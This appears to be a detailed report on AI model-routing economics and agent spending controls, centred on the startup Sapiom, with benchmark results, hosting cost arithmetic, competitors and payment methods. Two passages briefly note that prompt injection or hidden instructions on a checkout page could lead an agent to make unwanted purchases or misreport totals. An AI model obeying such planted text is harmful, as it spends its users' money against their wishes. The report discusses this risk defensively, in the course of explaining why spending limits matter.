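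Other work confirms that a model with lower token prices can cost more in total. *Budget-Aware Agentic Routing via Boundary-Guided Training* (2026) describes weak models that get stuck in loops, or reason wrongly at great length, until they cost more than strong ones. In *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), which tests agents in unfamiliar games, Kimi K3 had higher token prices than Claude Sonnet 5 but scored higher at a lower total cost, partly because it used fewer tokens.

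However, cheap models often still cost less when failures are counted. *Claw-Eval* (2026) ran each task three times and divided each model's total cost by the number of tasks it solved every time. GLM 5 Turbo cost $0.58 per task solved all three times, and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $2.67. GLM reached that standard on 57% of tasks, compared with 71% for Opus, and the dollar figures exclude the cost of completing the remaining tasks another way.

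### Errors over a long run

A small loss of reliability matters more in an agent than in a chatbot. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p* and the agent never recovers from a mistake, a run of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. A 50-step run therefore succeeds about 95% of the time at 99.9% reliability per step, but about 61% of the time at 99%. If a router switches to a model that looks almost as good on single calls, about a third of the runs could fail as a result.

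Real agents recover from some mistakes. In simulated tasks where Agarwal and colleagues carried out every tool call, 12% to 45% of successful turns, depending on the model, included recovery from a failed call. The formula is too pessimistic for many mistakes, though not for one like sending a customer's refund to the wrong account. On 6.6% of calls, the same team's router picked a model that failed when another would have succeeded. If that happened independently at each step, about half of ten-step runs would contain at least one avoidable error.

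Predicting which runs will need a strong model is also hard. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found only a modest relationship between experts' difficulty ratings and the tokens an agent used on the 500 SWE-bench tasks. About 7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes of human work used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. The best model for one role in an agent also depends on which models fill the other roles, according to *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* (2026), so choosing each one separately can give a poor combination.

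A router can let the cheap model start a task before deciding whether to switch. In *SWE-Router* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), a cheap model worked for three steps, and a small predictor then used the record of those steps to estimate whether it would succeed. If the estimate was too low, a stronger model started again from the original task, which avoids the costly handover that Ganz and colleagues measured. On a scale where 1 means solving as many tasks as the strong model at the cheap model's cost, the router scored 0.78 with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the cheap model and Gemini 3 Pro as the strong one. That was 0.15 higher than its score when given only the task description. At some settings it solved more tasks than Gemini alone, because the two models failed on different ones. However, Son and colleagues used a fixed average cost for each model, so the size of the saving on a real bill is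 less certain.

### Routers tested on whole tasks

*TwinRouterBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on choosing a model at every step. The researchers took runs in which a strong model had solved the task, swapped in cheaper models one step at a time, and checked whether the run still succeeded. This produced 970 examples, each labelled with the cheapest level of model that was good enough. They trained a simple predictor on these examples, then used it to choose models for live agents on 100 SWE-bench tasks.

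With Claude Opus 4.6 making every call, the agent solved 74 tasks for $54.73. With the trained router, it solved 75 for $25.66, a saving of 53%. These were the actual charges, so they include any cost of switching away from cached text. A rule-based version of the same router solved 73 tasks for $172.56, more than three times the cost without routing. A kNN router solved 75 but saved no money. It had not been trained on the new examples, though, so this doesn't show that kNN is the weaker method.

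The 53% warrants some caution because the 100 tasks came from only two software projects and were not a random sample. The result is also not fully independent, since the winning router is a version of UncommonRoute, a product of Commonstack AI, which hosts the benchmark's code.

The labelled examples also show that it is hard to guess which steps are easy. Only about 1% of simple tool calls and 2% of summaries and answers needed one of the two stronger levels of model, but 56% of the steps that involved reading or retrieving material did, slightly more than the 50% for writing code. Part of the difference arises because the tool calls came largely from easier tests. Even so, a rule that sends all reading to a cheap model would probably cause errors in coding work. Asking a frontier model to do the routing was no better. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised only 7 of 147 coding steps that needed the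 strongest level.

A company that wants to know how much a router would save has to run its agents live. Looking up what another model would have done at each step of an old run is unreliable, because switching models changes the steps that follow. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, tested this by stopping about 180 agent runs at two points each and continuing once with the same model and once with a different one. After an early switch, the next action was different in about three-quarters of cases, and no more than 8% of the later steps in the old record still applied. The models were small and solved at most 3% of tasks, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often a switch changes the final result.

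The router from Agarwal and colleagues was 3.7 points more accurate than GPT-5.4 on recorded conversations. On simulated tasks, where each call changed what came next, GPT-5.4 got 77.3% of turns right and the router got 72.7%. The two tests used different tasks, so the effect of each call on the next may not fully explain the reversal. GPT-5.4 cost 3.8 times as much as the router, and many companies would accept the router's lower accuracy for that saving.

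## Open-weight models on Sapiom's own servers, and its competitors

A router can only choose among the prices that model suppliers charge, but Sapiom also tried to supply some of the models itself. Albergotti reported in August that Sapiom served open-weight models from its own server racks in a San Jose data centre, while most other routing companies passed calls on to other companies' machines. He added that Sapiom charged no markup on the models it offered and billed customers for the computing instead.

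### The racks in San Jose

Albergotti's report is the only direct account of these servers, and The Next Web repeated it with attribution. Sapiom's August price list, *simple pricing for every stage*, gives the report some support. It listed "Sapiom-hosted intelligence" as part of every run but did not name the model or its location.

The servers were probably new. In April, *AI Model Access*, Sapiom's instructions for programmers, said that Sapiom sent customers' model calls through OpenRouter, a model marketplace. Sapiom still said this in June, and the address customers used for calls still had OpenRouter's name in it. The 400 models Sapiom advertised were OpenRouter's catalogue. Each call therefore went through two middlemen before reaching a model. By August, Sapiom was selling a router that competed with OpenRouter, its own supplier.

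Small companies often change a product before they update the instructions, so the June page may have been out of date. Sapiom could also have been running a few of its own servers alongside OpenRouter. But if the page was accurate, Sapiom had been serving models to customers for at most two months when it announced the round, which is a short time to learn how busy the machines would be.

Sapiom has not published how many servers it has, which chips they use, which models they run or what share of calls they answer. "Own racks" could mean that it bought the machines or that it leases them and rents the space.

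Sapiom can't run some calls on its servers in San Jose. Anthropic and OpenAI don't distribute the weights of their commercial models, as the software company Akka points out in the notes to its cost comparison, so a router with its own servers can only replace those models with open-weight ones. When a customer's agent needs Claude, Sapiom still has to buy the tokens from Anthropic or a reseller.

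For a Claude call, "no premium" means that the customer pays Anthropic's price. But an open-weight model has no single official price, because each host sets its own. Sapiom could sell tokens for $1 that cost it 56 cents to produce and still truthfully say that it charged no premium. Customers can check the claim only by comparing Sapiom's rates with those of other hosts, but in its August price list, Sapiom said only that it billed model access per token.

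### From the price of a server to the price of a token

For a company that runs an open-weight model itself, the main cost is the server. Suppose the server costs *P* dollars an hour and can produce *R* tokens a second at full capacity. *U* is its utilisation, the share of that capacity doing paid work. Then:

cost per million tokens = 1,000,000 × *P* / (3,600 × *R* × *U*)

A server that costs $4 an hour and generates 2,000 tokens a second produces 7.2 million tokens an hour when fully used, at $0.56 per million. At 25% utilisation it sells 1.8 million tokens an hour at a cost of $2.22 per million, and at 10% the cost rises to $5.56 per million. The hourly price and speed are round numbers for illustration, and real figures vary widely with the chip and the model.

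Doubling a server's utilisation saves as much as halving its rent or doubling its speed. Utilisation is the hardest of the three for a small company to control, because it depends on when customers' agents run. A server that is busy for six hours a day has a utilisation of 25%.

If Sapiom owns its machines, *P* is the purchase price spread over their working life, plus electricity, space and staff. Sapiom pays nearly all of that even if no one sends a call. The customer with 34,000 agents a day is perhaps a third of its business. If Sapiom had bought servers for that customer and then lost the account, a fleet running at 60% of capacity would have fallen to 40%, and the cost of each remaining token would have risen by half.

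### Batching

Producing 2,000 tokens a second depends on serving many customers at once. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the server's chips have to read the model's parameters from memory. With a single request, that reading takes far longer than the arithmetic, so most of the chips' computing power goes unused. Batching processes many requests together, so the chips can read the parameters once and use them to write the next token of every request.

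Suppose the chips must read 40 gigabytes of parameters for each token, and their memory delivers 4,000 gigabytes a second. Each reading takes a hundredth of a second, so a single request gets 100 tokens a second. On a server that costs $4 an hour, those tokens cost $11.11 per million. If 20 requests share each reading, the server writes 2,000 tokens a second and the cost falls to $0.56 per million. With only five requests in the batch, the cost is $2.22. A server can therefore run constantly and still have a utilisation of 25%, because its batches are mostly empty.

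Agents make batches harder to fill because the server has to keep the processed record of each request in memory, the same record that prompt caching reuses, and agents' records are long. If a record takes up 100 kilobytes per token, the 100-step run in the earlier example ends with a record of 203,000 tokens that occupies about 20 gigabytes. A server with 100 gigabytes free could hold four such agents at once, or 100 agents with records of 10,000 tokens. In this example, a batch of four produces 400 tokens a second, which raises the cost to $2.78 per million tokens, and somewhat more once the time to read the records is included. Larger servers and models with more compact records reduce the problem, but a host whose customers run long agents will still pay more per token than one whose customers ask short questions.

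Input is cheaper to process than output. The server has all of the input text in advance and can work on many of its tokens at once, so it processes input much faster than it generates output. Hosts therefore charge separate prices for the two, and the formula here is best read as the cost of output.

Larger batches produce more tokens per dollar, but each customer waits longer for a reply. Sail Research, another San Francisco startup, has built its business on accepting that delay. Its founder Neil Movva told Lazarus (2026), in *former Apple engineer thinks AI infrastructure is built for the wrong future*, that other companies optimise for quick replies while "we just care about throughput". This makes Sail unsuitable for live chatbots or voice assistants, but it suits an agent that spends four hours looking for bugs in a codebase, because nobody is waiting for each reply.

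### Open-weight and frontier prices

The table compares list prices per million tokens, and the last column applies them to the 100-step run without caching. The open-weight prices come from *Open-weight models, wholesale prices* by Doubleword, a company that hosts such models. They are its rates for "async" requests, which normally means the customer doesn't need an immediate reply. The price for GPT-5.6 Sol is OpenAI's standard rate in August, as recorded by Akka, but OpenAI was selling the model at half that rate at the time.

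| Model | Weights | Input | Output | 100-step run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | $8.00 | $40.00 | $85.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $5.00 | $30.00 | $53.50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | $4.00 | $20.00 | $42.60 |
| Muse-Spark-Open | Open | $1.25 | $4.25 | $13.21 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Open | $0.12 | $0.48 | $1.27 |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash costs about one sixty-seventh as much as Fable for the same run. A gap that large makes a tenfold saving arithmetically easy, but it is between one of the cheapest open-weight models and one of the most expensive frontier models. The two open-weight models also differ tenfold in cost.

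With cached text discounted, Fable completes the 100-step run for $6.07, less than half the cost of Muse-Spark-Open without caching. A company that moved from a well-cached frontier model to a mid-priced open-weight one could pay more, unless the new host also gave a large discount for repeated text. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would still be cheaper even without caching, since it could take about 220 steps on the same task before it cost as much as Fable's 100.

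Doubleword's price also leaves a new host little margin. To earn $4 an hour from output at $0.48 per million tokens, a server has to generate about 2,300 tokens per second continuously. At 25% utilisation, it would need a capacity of about 9,300 tokens per second. The server in the example couldn't match Doubleword's output price even at full use, so a competing host would need cheaper machines, faster software or substantial income from input tokens.

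The best open-weight models in late 2026 are some months behind the best frontier models. For a lot of work this hardly matters, because older models do it well enough. Zerbib told Albergotti that an expensive frontier model doesn't make sense "in 95% of cases". He gave no evidence for the figure and didn't define a case, which could be a call, a run or a customer. He also conceded that software developers, the biggest buyers of tokens, still preferred the most powerful models. Their preference is understandable, because errors add up over a long run.

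A gap measured in months is also a poor guide to how capable any particular model is. The cheapest open-weight models are usually not the most capable, and "Flash" normally marks the smaller, faster version in a family. A customer therefore can't count on getting the best open-weight model's ability at the lowest price.

### Paying by the run

Sapiom charged for Runtime, its service for hosting finished agents, by the run instead of by the token. The $200 monthly plan included 2,000 runs, or 10 cents each, and every further run cost 50 cents. The average price therefore rose with use, the reverse of a normal volume discount. A customer with 3,000 runs paid $700, or 23 cents a run, and one with 5,000 paid $1,700, or 34 cents. This gave growing customers good reason to ask about the top plan, for which Sapiom negotiated the price. A company that ran 34,000 agents once a day for a month would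 have owed about $509,000 at the published rate, so it surely had a negotiated price.

The free plan, with ten free runs a day and $1 for each extra run, cost less than the $200 plan for users who made fewer than about 500 runs in a 30-day month, if they spread the runs evenly. For those who signed up in August and kept 50 free runs a day, the break-even point was about 1,700 runs.

Sapiom charged extra for tools, even though it listed search and browser automation among the capabilities included in a run. At the August rates, an agent in production that made 20 web searches and extracted five pages added 17 cents to a 10-cent run. Tokens from models other than Sapiom's built-in one also appear to have cost extra, since the price list showed "AI model access" as a metered service.

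The built-in model was the main cost left in the flat price, and that cost depends on the length of the run. Doubleword's price for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash can stand in for Sapiom's unknown cost. On the same assumptions as the 100-step example and without caching, a 10-step run uses about 2 cents of tokens, a 26-step run 10 cents and a 50-step run 34 cents. A customer would pay $200 for 2,000 runs whether they used about $38 of tokens at 10 steps each or $672 at 50 steps each. Caching on Sapiom's servers would lower these costs, but long runs would still cost much more than short ones.

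With no limit, Sapiom would have lost money on the second customer. It would also have attracted more companies with long runs, since they gain most from a flat price, while those with short runs do better paying by the token. Sapiom's limit was an "intelligence allowance per run", which was higher on the $200 plan than on the free one. It didn't publish the size of the allowance or explain what happened when a run used it up. Sapiom might have stopped the agent, switched it to a weaker model or started charging by the token.

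Sapiom covered the cost of an expensive run only up to a limit that customers couldn't see. It also paid for its own platform's failures and for automatic retries, which didn't count as runs. Customers paid for tools and outside models, and they paid the full price even when a run was shorter than that price assumed. To compare Runtime with an ordinary bill for tokens, a buyer would first have needed to know the limit.

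A flat price per run is hard to reconcile with charging customers directly for computing. A customer who pays 10 cents for a run that uses 2 cents of tokens is paying for more than computing. Albergotti wrote of "no premium" when covering the launch of Router, which handles single calls, while the price per run was for Runtime and also covered hosting, retries and records. The two descriptions therefore most likely apply to different products. If so, the claim of no markup may be true of Router, but it isn't evidence of Sapiom's margin on a run.

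### Eighty competitors

Albergotti included the main objection to Sapiom's business in his report, which is that routing may already be a commodity. Buyers of a commodity can get much the same product from many sellers, so they choose by price. Amazon and Microsoft include routing in Bedrock and Azure, their services for selling access to AI models, and open-source routers are free. OpenRouter handled 25 trillion tokens a week and offered both an automatic router and Fusion, which combines several cheap models to try to match a frontier model. One market tracker counted 80 active competitors.

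More routers have appeared since. Axios' *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (2026) described a test of TrustedRouter, an open-source product, in which the reporter was using a DeepSeek model within 30 seconds. Meta was reportedly building a router called Switchboard, partly to cut its own costs. Ramp, an expense-management company, was developing one too, according to Axios' *What's behind Stripe's OpenRouter move* (2026). In November, Branscombe's *As demand for model routing intensifies, Agent Router is the open-source alternative* (2026) reported that the developers of an open-source gateway had renamed it and moved it to a new foundation to attract both people experimenting with AI and the teams that have to control it.

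The number of rivals depends on what counts as one, but there are enough to keep prices down. Frontier's market guide *Rent the Models. Own the Rules* (November 2026) profiles 56 routers and gateways. Some choose a model automatically, while others only provide a common connection to many models, so neither 56 nor 80 is a count of products like Sapiom's.

Sapiom's competitor DigitalOcean, a cloud company, also hosts some models on its own servers. It resells others and includes routing in the same service, according to its *Inference Pricing*. Customers can choose a "serverless" deployment, where they typically pay by the token and the host bears the cost of idle machines, or a dedicated one, where they rent the capacity and bear that cost themselves. Albergotti's phrase about charging directly for compute could describe either arrangement at Sapiom, though the per-token billing in the price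 list suggests the serverless one.

Sail competes for the other half of the business, low-cost inference for agents. Dina (2026) reported in *Sail raises $80M to make AI agents cheaper to run* that the company had raised $80 million in a seed round and a Series A, announced together in June at a $450 million valuation. That is $30 million more than Sapiom has raised in total, even though Sail concentrates on serving models and does not handle routing or payments. According to Lazarus, Sail was processing trillions of tokens a week three months after launch. Sail also claims large savings, but its scale is the greater threat to a small host, because a company processing that many tokens can fill its batches.

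### Stripe buys OpenRouter

When Goldman wrote about routers on 9 August, OpenRouter was reportedly discussing a sale to the payments company Stripe at a valuation of up to $10 billion. Stripe announced an agreement ten days later. Neither company gave a price, and SiliconANGLE's *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter in reported $7.5B deal* (2026) lists three conflicting reports: more than $7 billion from Bloomberg, $7.5 billion from The New York Times and more than $8 billion, mostly in stock, from Axios. OpenRouter expected the sale to close within weeks, but Stripe (2026) didn't announce its completion until 10 November, nearly twelve weeks after the agreement.

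The price counts against the view that routing has become a commodity. OpenRouter keeps about 5% of what customers spend on models, and in March its revenue was running at about $50 million a year, which implies that customers were spending roughly $1 billion a year. Stripe paid about 150 times that revenue, and five or six times OpenRouter's May valuation. Stripe was also buying fast growth. OpenRouter's revenue had been running at only $19 million a year at the end of 2025, and by the time of the deal OpenRouter (2026) reported a volume of more than 10 trillion tokens a day, far above the earlier figure of 25 trillion a week.

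A high price for the market leader doesn't help the other 79, though. Albergotti (2026), in *Stripe agrees to acquire OpenRouter for $8 billion*, argued that Stripe could use the deal to turn routing into a commodity. Stripe earns its money elsewhere, so it can accept thin margins on each call to win and keep customers. A startup that depends on those margins can't do the same for long.

Stripe now also owns close equivalents of most of what Sapiom sold in August. It already had payments, billing by the token and, through earlier acquisitions, usage-based billing and digital wallets. Menlo Ventures is an investor in both OpenRouter and Sapiom, so at least one of Sapiom's backers did well from the sale. Sapiom has not said why it returned to payments. The timing suggests a retreat from a market that Stripe had just entered, but Sapiom would still have faced Stripe in payments, which are Stripe's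 main business.

### Whether owning servers is an advantage

According to The Next Web, Sapiom was betting that owning the inference and the controls around it would separate "a feature from a company". If routing is free, a business has to make money from something else, and Sapiom had computing and spending controls to sell.

The utilisation formula can be used to estimate roughly what the servers could be worth. Suppose a specialist host runs the $4 server at 60% utilisation, so a million tokens cost it $0.93. It adds 20% for profit and sells through OpenRouter, which adds its 5%, so the customer pays $1.17. Sapiom, with an identical server and no middleman, would break even at that price at 48% utilisation. At 25%, it would spend $2.22 per million tokens, which its customers could buy elsewhere for about half as much.

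If Sapiom matched the specialist's 60%, it could sell at cost for $0.93, a saving of 21%. That is worth having, but it is small compared with the price gap between Fable and a cheap open-weight model, which a customer can use through any router. Owning the servers therefore adds little to the saving from using open-weight models. Avoiding OpenRouter's fee adds even less, about $5,000 on a monthly bill of $100,000.

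One benefit of combining a router with servers is that the servers can be kept busier. An ordinary host has to wait for calls to arrive, while a company that runs a router can send suitable calls to its own machines first and use other hosts when those are full. It can buy only enough servers for the quietest part of the day, keep them busy around the clock and rent extra capacity for the peaks. Calls from agents that don't need an immediate answer can fill any gaps at night. Sapiom could have reached high utilisation this way even with a small fleet, although nothing it has published describes such an arrangement.

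The same benefit creates a conflict of interest. An idle server costs its owner almost as much as a busy one, so every call Sapiom moves from another company's model to its own is nearly pure gain, even if the other model would have done the job better. OpenRouter, which doesn't have this incentive in the same form, promised when it announced the sale that it would keep routing calls solely by what is best for the user. Customers of a router with its own servers have reason to check the quality of the work and the record of which model answered each call.

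Sapiom's servers were partly a bet that computing would stay scarce. Movva told Lazarus in June that token prices had been flat or rising for six months and that demand for computing was growing faster than supply. In those conditions, a company that already owns its machines has a fixed cost while its rivals pay rising rents. If newer chips or a glut of capacity bring prices down, the owner is left with expensive old machines, while a middleman can change supplier.

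Albergotti thinks the best customers for such a company are small and medium-sized businesses, because large ones can do the work themselves or hire consultants. This somewhat weakens the commodity objection, since a free router still needs an engineer to install it, monitor it and decide what it may do, and a firm of ten people may prefer to pay for a service. Goldman's article suggests that controls are valuable too. In it, Salesforce's chief architect, David Ward, expects routers to handle trust and compliance, such as which company data an agent may see. But Salesforce sells that kind of control itself, so Sapiom would have had competition there.

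### Reliability and dependence on one supplier

OpenRouter's Chris Clark disputes that routing is easy to copy. He told Goldman that a reliable service has to watch thousands of connections to models, react quickly when one fails or changes its specifications, and keep checking things like how each host configures its chips and handles data. He said his rivals would find it "a harder problem to get right than they anticipate". Clark has an obvious interest in discouraging competitors, but the work he describes is real. Connecting to a DeepSeek model in 30 seconds doesn't show that a router will keep working when a host fails.

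Reliability also raises the cost of owning servers, because it requires spare capacity. A company with two servers that wants to survive the loss of one can't plan to use more than half of its capacity. With four servers the limit is 75%, and with 20 it is 95%. On the figures used here, this protection raises the minimum cost of a million tokens to $1.11 with two servers and $0.58 with 20. A small host can avoid most of this extra cost by sending calls to other hosts in an emergency, but then it needs the connections that Clark says are hard to maintain.

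Reliability has become another reason to use a router, besides cost. Florian Douetteau, chief executive of the AI software company Dataiku, told Goldman that restrictions on access to Anthropic's Fable model had made customers around the world reconsider relying on one supplier. He recalled a Fortune 500 company's chief information officer who discovered late on a Friday that a model behind a critical process might be unavailable on Monday. A company that already has a router can move such work to another model over the weekend, provided it has tested that the other model can do it.

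Open-weight models are especially useful as a backup. Once a host has a copy of the weights, the maker can't easily switch the model off, and if one host closes, another can serve the same model. Sapiom's servers offered this protection against trouble at Anthropic or OpenAI, but less against trouble at Sapiom itself, whose only reported servers were in one data centre and whose Router may no longer be open to new customers. Companies that used only Router could have left as easily as they joined, but those that had built their agents on Runtime would have had to find a new place to run them.

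## Spending limits, records and payments

A company can pay very little per token and still lose a lot of money overnight if an agent gets stuck and nobody notices. Sapiom therefore sold spending limits for agents as well as cheaper models. It warned customers that without limits, every agent with a key to a paid service has "a blank check".

### From request to record

According to Sapiom's *Governance*, when the parcel agent needs to send its one-cent text message, it asks Sapiom for the service, and Sapiom checks the request against the customer's rules. If the cost is within the limits, the text goes out. Otherwise, Sapiom blocks the request and returns an error to the agent. In both cases, it logs the agent's identity, the cost and the result of the check. Sapiom says the delay is milliseconds, which would hardly matter compared with the time a model takes to reply.

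A rule can limit the dollars an agent spends per run, day, week or month, or the number of calls or tokens it uses, according to Sapiom's *Setting Up Rules*. Customers can restrict a rule to a single service, such as web search, and apply it to one agent, a group or all of them. Sapiom recommends setting an alert at 80% of a limit so someone can adjust the limit before the agent stops.

The sample rule in Sapiom's *Create a new rule* caps an agent's spending at $10 in any rolling 24-hour period, so the agent can't spend $10 just before midnight and another $10 just after. The cap appears to apply to each agent separately, in which case 1,000 agents could spend a total of $10,000 a day.

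In August, Sapiom offered only account-level rules on its free plan and kept per-agent rules for paying customers. On a free account, one faulty agent could use up the budget it shared with all the others.

### A loop at 40 cents a step

Suppose an agent keeps repeating a step that costs $0.40, with a spending cap of $10 per run. After 25 steps it reaches the cap, and Sapiom blocks the next step. If each step takes ten seconds, this happens after about four minutes. Without a cap, the loop would cost $144 an hour.

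The same fault often affects many runs at once, for example when a tool they all use stops working. The table assumes the account has spent nothing else that day.

| Runs stuck at once | Steps each | Total spent | Cap that stops them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | $10 | Per run |
| 10 | 25 | $100 | Per run |
| 20 | 25 | $200 | Both |
| 100 | 5 | $200 | Daily |
| 500 | 1 | $200 | Daily |

With 100 stuck runs, the per-run cap alone would allow a loss of $1,000. The daily cap limits the loss to $200, but Sapiom would then refuse requests from every agent on the account, including those working properly. A daily cap for each agent would stop only the faulty one. Daily caps also limit losses from repeated restarts, since each new run gets another $10.

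Simultaneous requests can also push spending over a limit. Suppose an account is 40 cents below its daily cap when 100 runs each request another 40-cent step. If Sapiom compared every request with the same running total before adding any of them, it would approve all 100 and the account would go $39.60 over. Adding each request's cost to the total as part of the check prevents this, as Kova Wallet's *SpendingLimitRule* describes for a digital wallet. Sapiom's instructions for setting rules don't explain how it handles simultaneous requests.

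A per-run cap also works only if Sapiom can match each call to a run. According to Sapiom, calls that an application sent directly to Router had no agent run or step attached. Zerbib said most teams started with Router. Many of them therefore probably had to rely on daily or monthly limits.

### Checking a cost before anyone knows it

A model call has no exact price until the model finishes writing, because the price depends on how many tokens the reply contains. Polygon's *Per-inference billing for AI APIs* describes the usual solution, in which the buyer authorises a maximum and the seller charges the actual amount. In an example from Base, the buyer authorises 10 cents and pays 4.

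Sapiom used this method in the spring. A developer set the maximum number of tokens the model could write, and Sapiom calculated the most the call could cost. The customer authorised that amount but paid only for the tokens the model produced. Sapiom would also estimate the maximum price of a call without running it.

The maximum can be far above the real cost. Sapiom's default maximum was 4,096 output tokens, which would cost 16 cents on Claude Fable 5.2, while the 500 tokens in the earlier examples cost 2 cents. Checking against the maximum prevents overspending but blocks some calls that the budget could have covered. In the loop, if each 40-cent step had a maximum of 60 cents, Sapiom would stop the run after 24 steps instead of 25. The difference is small for one run, but 300 such calls in progress at once would reserve $180 of the $200 daily budget and spend only $120. A developer can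 lower the maximum, but this may cut off some replies.

A check against an estimate has the opposite problem, because the final cost can exceed the estimate. The sample data in Sapiom's *Create a new transaction* has an estimate of 5 cents and a final cost of 25 cents. Those numbers are placeholders, but Sapiom clearly expected the two to differ, because *List transaction costs* includes a field linking a final cost to the estimate it replaces.

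The cost of input can be uncertain too, since it depends on whether the agent's record is still in the cache. With Router, the price per token also depends on which model it picks, so an exact cost check has to come after that choice.

### What a cap cannot do

A spending cap limits losses but doesn't make the work cheaper. The 50-step run on Fable in the earlier example costs $22.60 without caching. Under a $10 cap, Sapiom would stop it after 32 steps, when the customer had spent $9.86 on an unfinished task. With caching, the same run costs $2.55 and finishes well under the cap. When runs that are working normally hit a cap, it is therefore worth checking for waste before raising the cap.

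Stopping an agent halfway can also cause problems. If the parcel agent reaches its limit after ordering a replacement but before sending the text, the customer hears nothing and may complain again. A new run could then ship a second replacement. Sapiom leaves the developer's code to handle the error, and Sapiom's sample code only prints a message. A better design would save the agent's progress and ask a person for more money. A developer could have arranged this with Runtime, which Sapiom built to pause for an approval and resume at a named step, but it doesn't appear to have happened automatically when a run hit a limit.

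A spending cap also doesn't prevent wasteful purchases. An agent with a $10 limit can still spend $9 on useless web searches. Sapiom lists prompt injection, where outside text tricks an agent into following an attacker's instructions, among the causes of runaway costs. A cap limits how much the attacker can make the agent spend, but any purchase under the limit goes through. Restricting which services the agent may use helps somewhat more, since there are fewer things the attacker can make it buy.

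### The record of what an agent did

Each logged transaction includes the agent, the service, the status and the cost, and model calls can also include the model and the number of tokens. Customers can filter the log by agent, service, status, date or the rule that Sapiom applied, according to Sapiom's *List transactions*. An engineer could, for example, find every request that a $10 cap blocked last week.

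Sapiom's *Inspect a run* describes a more detailed record for agents on Runtime in October, with the input, output and logs of every attempt at every step. However, the record showed the charge only for the whole run. A customer could see that one step had taken six attempts but not what the five failures cost, which is a serious gap in a product meant to reduce costs. Sapiom did at least choose to omit that figure rather than guess it.

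In its August release, Sapiom promised "a complete audit trail" of every action. On its price list, only the top plan included the audit trail, while customers on other plans got receipts and a breakdown of each run's cost.

The record also comes from Sapiom, the seller. A company that buys tokens directly from Anthropic can compare its logs with Anthropic's invoice, but a company that buys them through Sapiom doesn't get that invoice. Fireblocks, which holds digital assets for businesses, tells customers to compare each payment's transfer on a public blockchain with the entry kept by the merchant's payment service. Sapiom's customers could make a similar check by keeping their own count of tokens.

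### Buying with a person's card

By late November, Sapiom had documented a way for agents to buy from merchants with a person's saved card. The agent tells Sapiom what it is buying and which card to use. Sapiom releases the card only after it has the merchant, items, total and currency. If the merchant supports the Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard that lets software use a shop's checkout, Sapiom opens the checkout and gets the items and total from the merchant. For any other merchant, the agent reads them from the checkout page and sends them to Sapiom.

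Sapiom then applies the spending limits and approval rules, and the buyer approves the purchase on a page that Sapiom hosts. The agent's browser session fills in the checkout form with a placeholder card that Sapiom has tied to that transaction alone. A component called Browser Pay relays the placeholder, and Sapiom sends the real card number, which the agent never sees, to the merchant's payment processor. The last step is confirmation from the merchant, because a submitted payment doesn't prove that the merchant accepted the order. The agent can cancel at any time before it pays.

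Checking the spending limit in advance works better for a purchase than for a model call, because the total is fixed before anyone pays. The check is less reliable when the merchant doesn't use the protocol, because both the check and the buyer's approval then depend on what the agent reports. An agent that misreads the merchant's page, or follows hidden instructions on it, could report the wrong item or total.

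A rival method, in Crossmint's *Browser checkout*, reduces that risk by giving the agent a virtual card that works only up to a set amount, at a set merchant and for a limited time. If the agent reports $40 and the merchant tries to charge $400, the charge should fail. Sapiom limits the damage by letting companies issue a separate key for each buyer. According to Sapiom, each key gives access only to that buyer's cards and transactions and can't be used to cancel a card's budget.

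Sapiom keeps the request, approval, payment attempt and outcome in one record, which would help in a dispute. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) notes that the first question in such disputes is whether the agent stayed within the authority the consumer gave it. The law firm describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which creates cryptographically signed records of the user's instructions and of the specific purchase. A signed record is stronger evidence than an ordinary log because later changes to it can be detected.

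### Where control belongs

Dragonfly's Qureshi complained that chief technology officers now hand out real money "with no visibility into where it goes". He wanted spending checked as it happens, "at the point where agents act and money moves", and not just reported on a dashboard.

His argument is strongest where agents spend quickly. In the example with 100 stuck runs, the account loses $40 every ten seconds. If an engineer takes 15 minutes to respond to an alert, the account has already lost $3,600, while the daily cap stops the runs at $200, in under a minute.

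But dashboards are meant to fix poor visibility. Sapiom's *Product Overview* listed its own dashboard first among the product's features, and Sapiom advised customers to use it to learn what normal spending looked like before they set limits. Slow waste also shows up only in reports. An agent whose cost per run rises from $1 to $3 never reaches a $10 cap, yet its bill has tripled. A company needs both reports and limits, and Qureshi, whose firm had just led the funding round, had reason to stress limits, which are harder to build.

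He also called Sapiom the only team his firm had seen do this at scale. Others were making the same argument. Two days before the announcement, Docker (2026), whose software runs programs in isolated containers, wrote that controls have to sit where the agent runs. Docker had launched its own controls in May, though they cover what agents may do in general, not just spending.

Payment firms can stop a purchase before the money moves, as Qureshi wants. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* offers each agent a virtual card with its own spending limit and restrictions on types of merchant. Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* describes a service, Link, in which a customer approves each request before the agent gets anything to pay with. Link was handling payments for about 200 agents in October, according to Konrad (2026) in *Data*. PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* (2026) reports that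 Ramp, Mercury, Corpay and Sunrate offer corporate cards for agents.

Fireblocks adds a cap on losses that holds even if the rules are wrong. A company gives each agent its own account and puts in only a small working balance, so the agent can't lose more than that even if someone takes over its computer. Fireblocks also recommends requiring two people to approve any change to the rules.

A bank can refuse payments that any of these firms would allow. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reports that in November JPMorgan Chase was blocking AI agents from shopping with card details its customers had given them. Sapiom's placeholder hides the card number from the agent, which may or may not satisfy a bank with such a policy.

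Card limits are less useful for model bills. If a model maker charges a company's card once a month, the card's limit can't stop an agent that gets stuck in a loop before the charge, but the model maker can because it counts the tokens. Developers can cap the length of each reply, and model makers generally let customers set a monthly limit. But a limit set at Anthropic doesn't cover what the same agent spends at OpenAI or on text messages.

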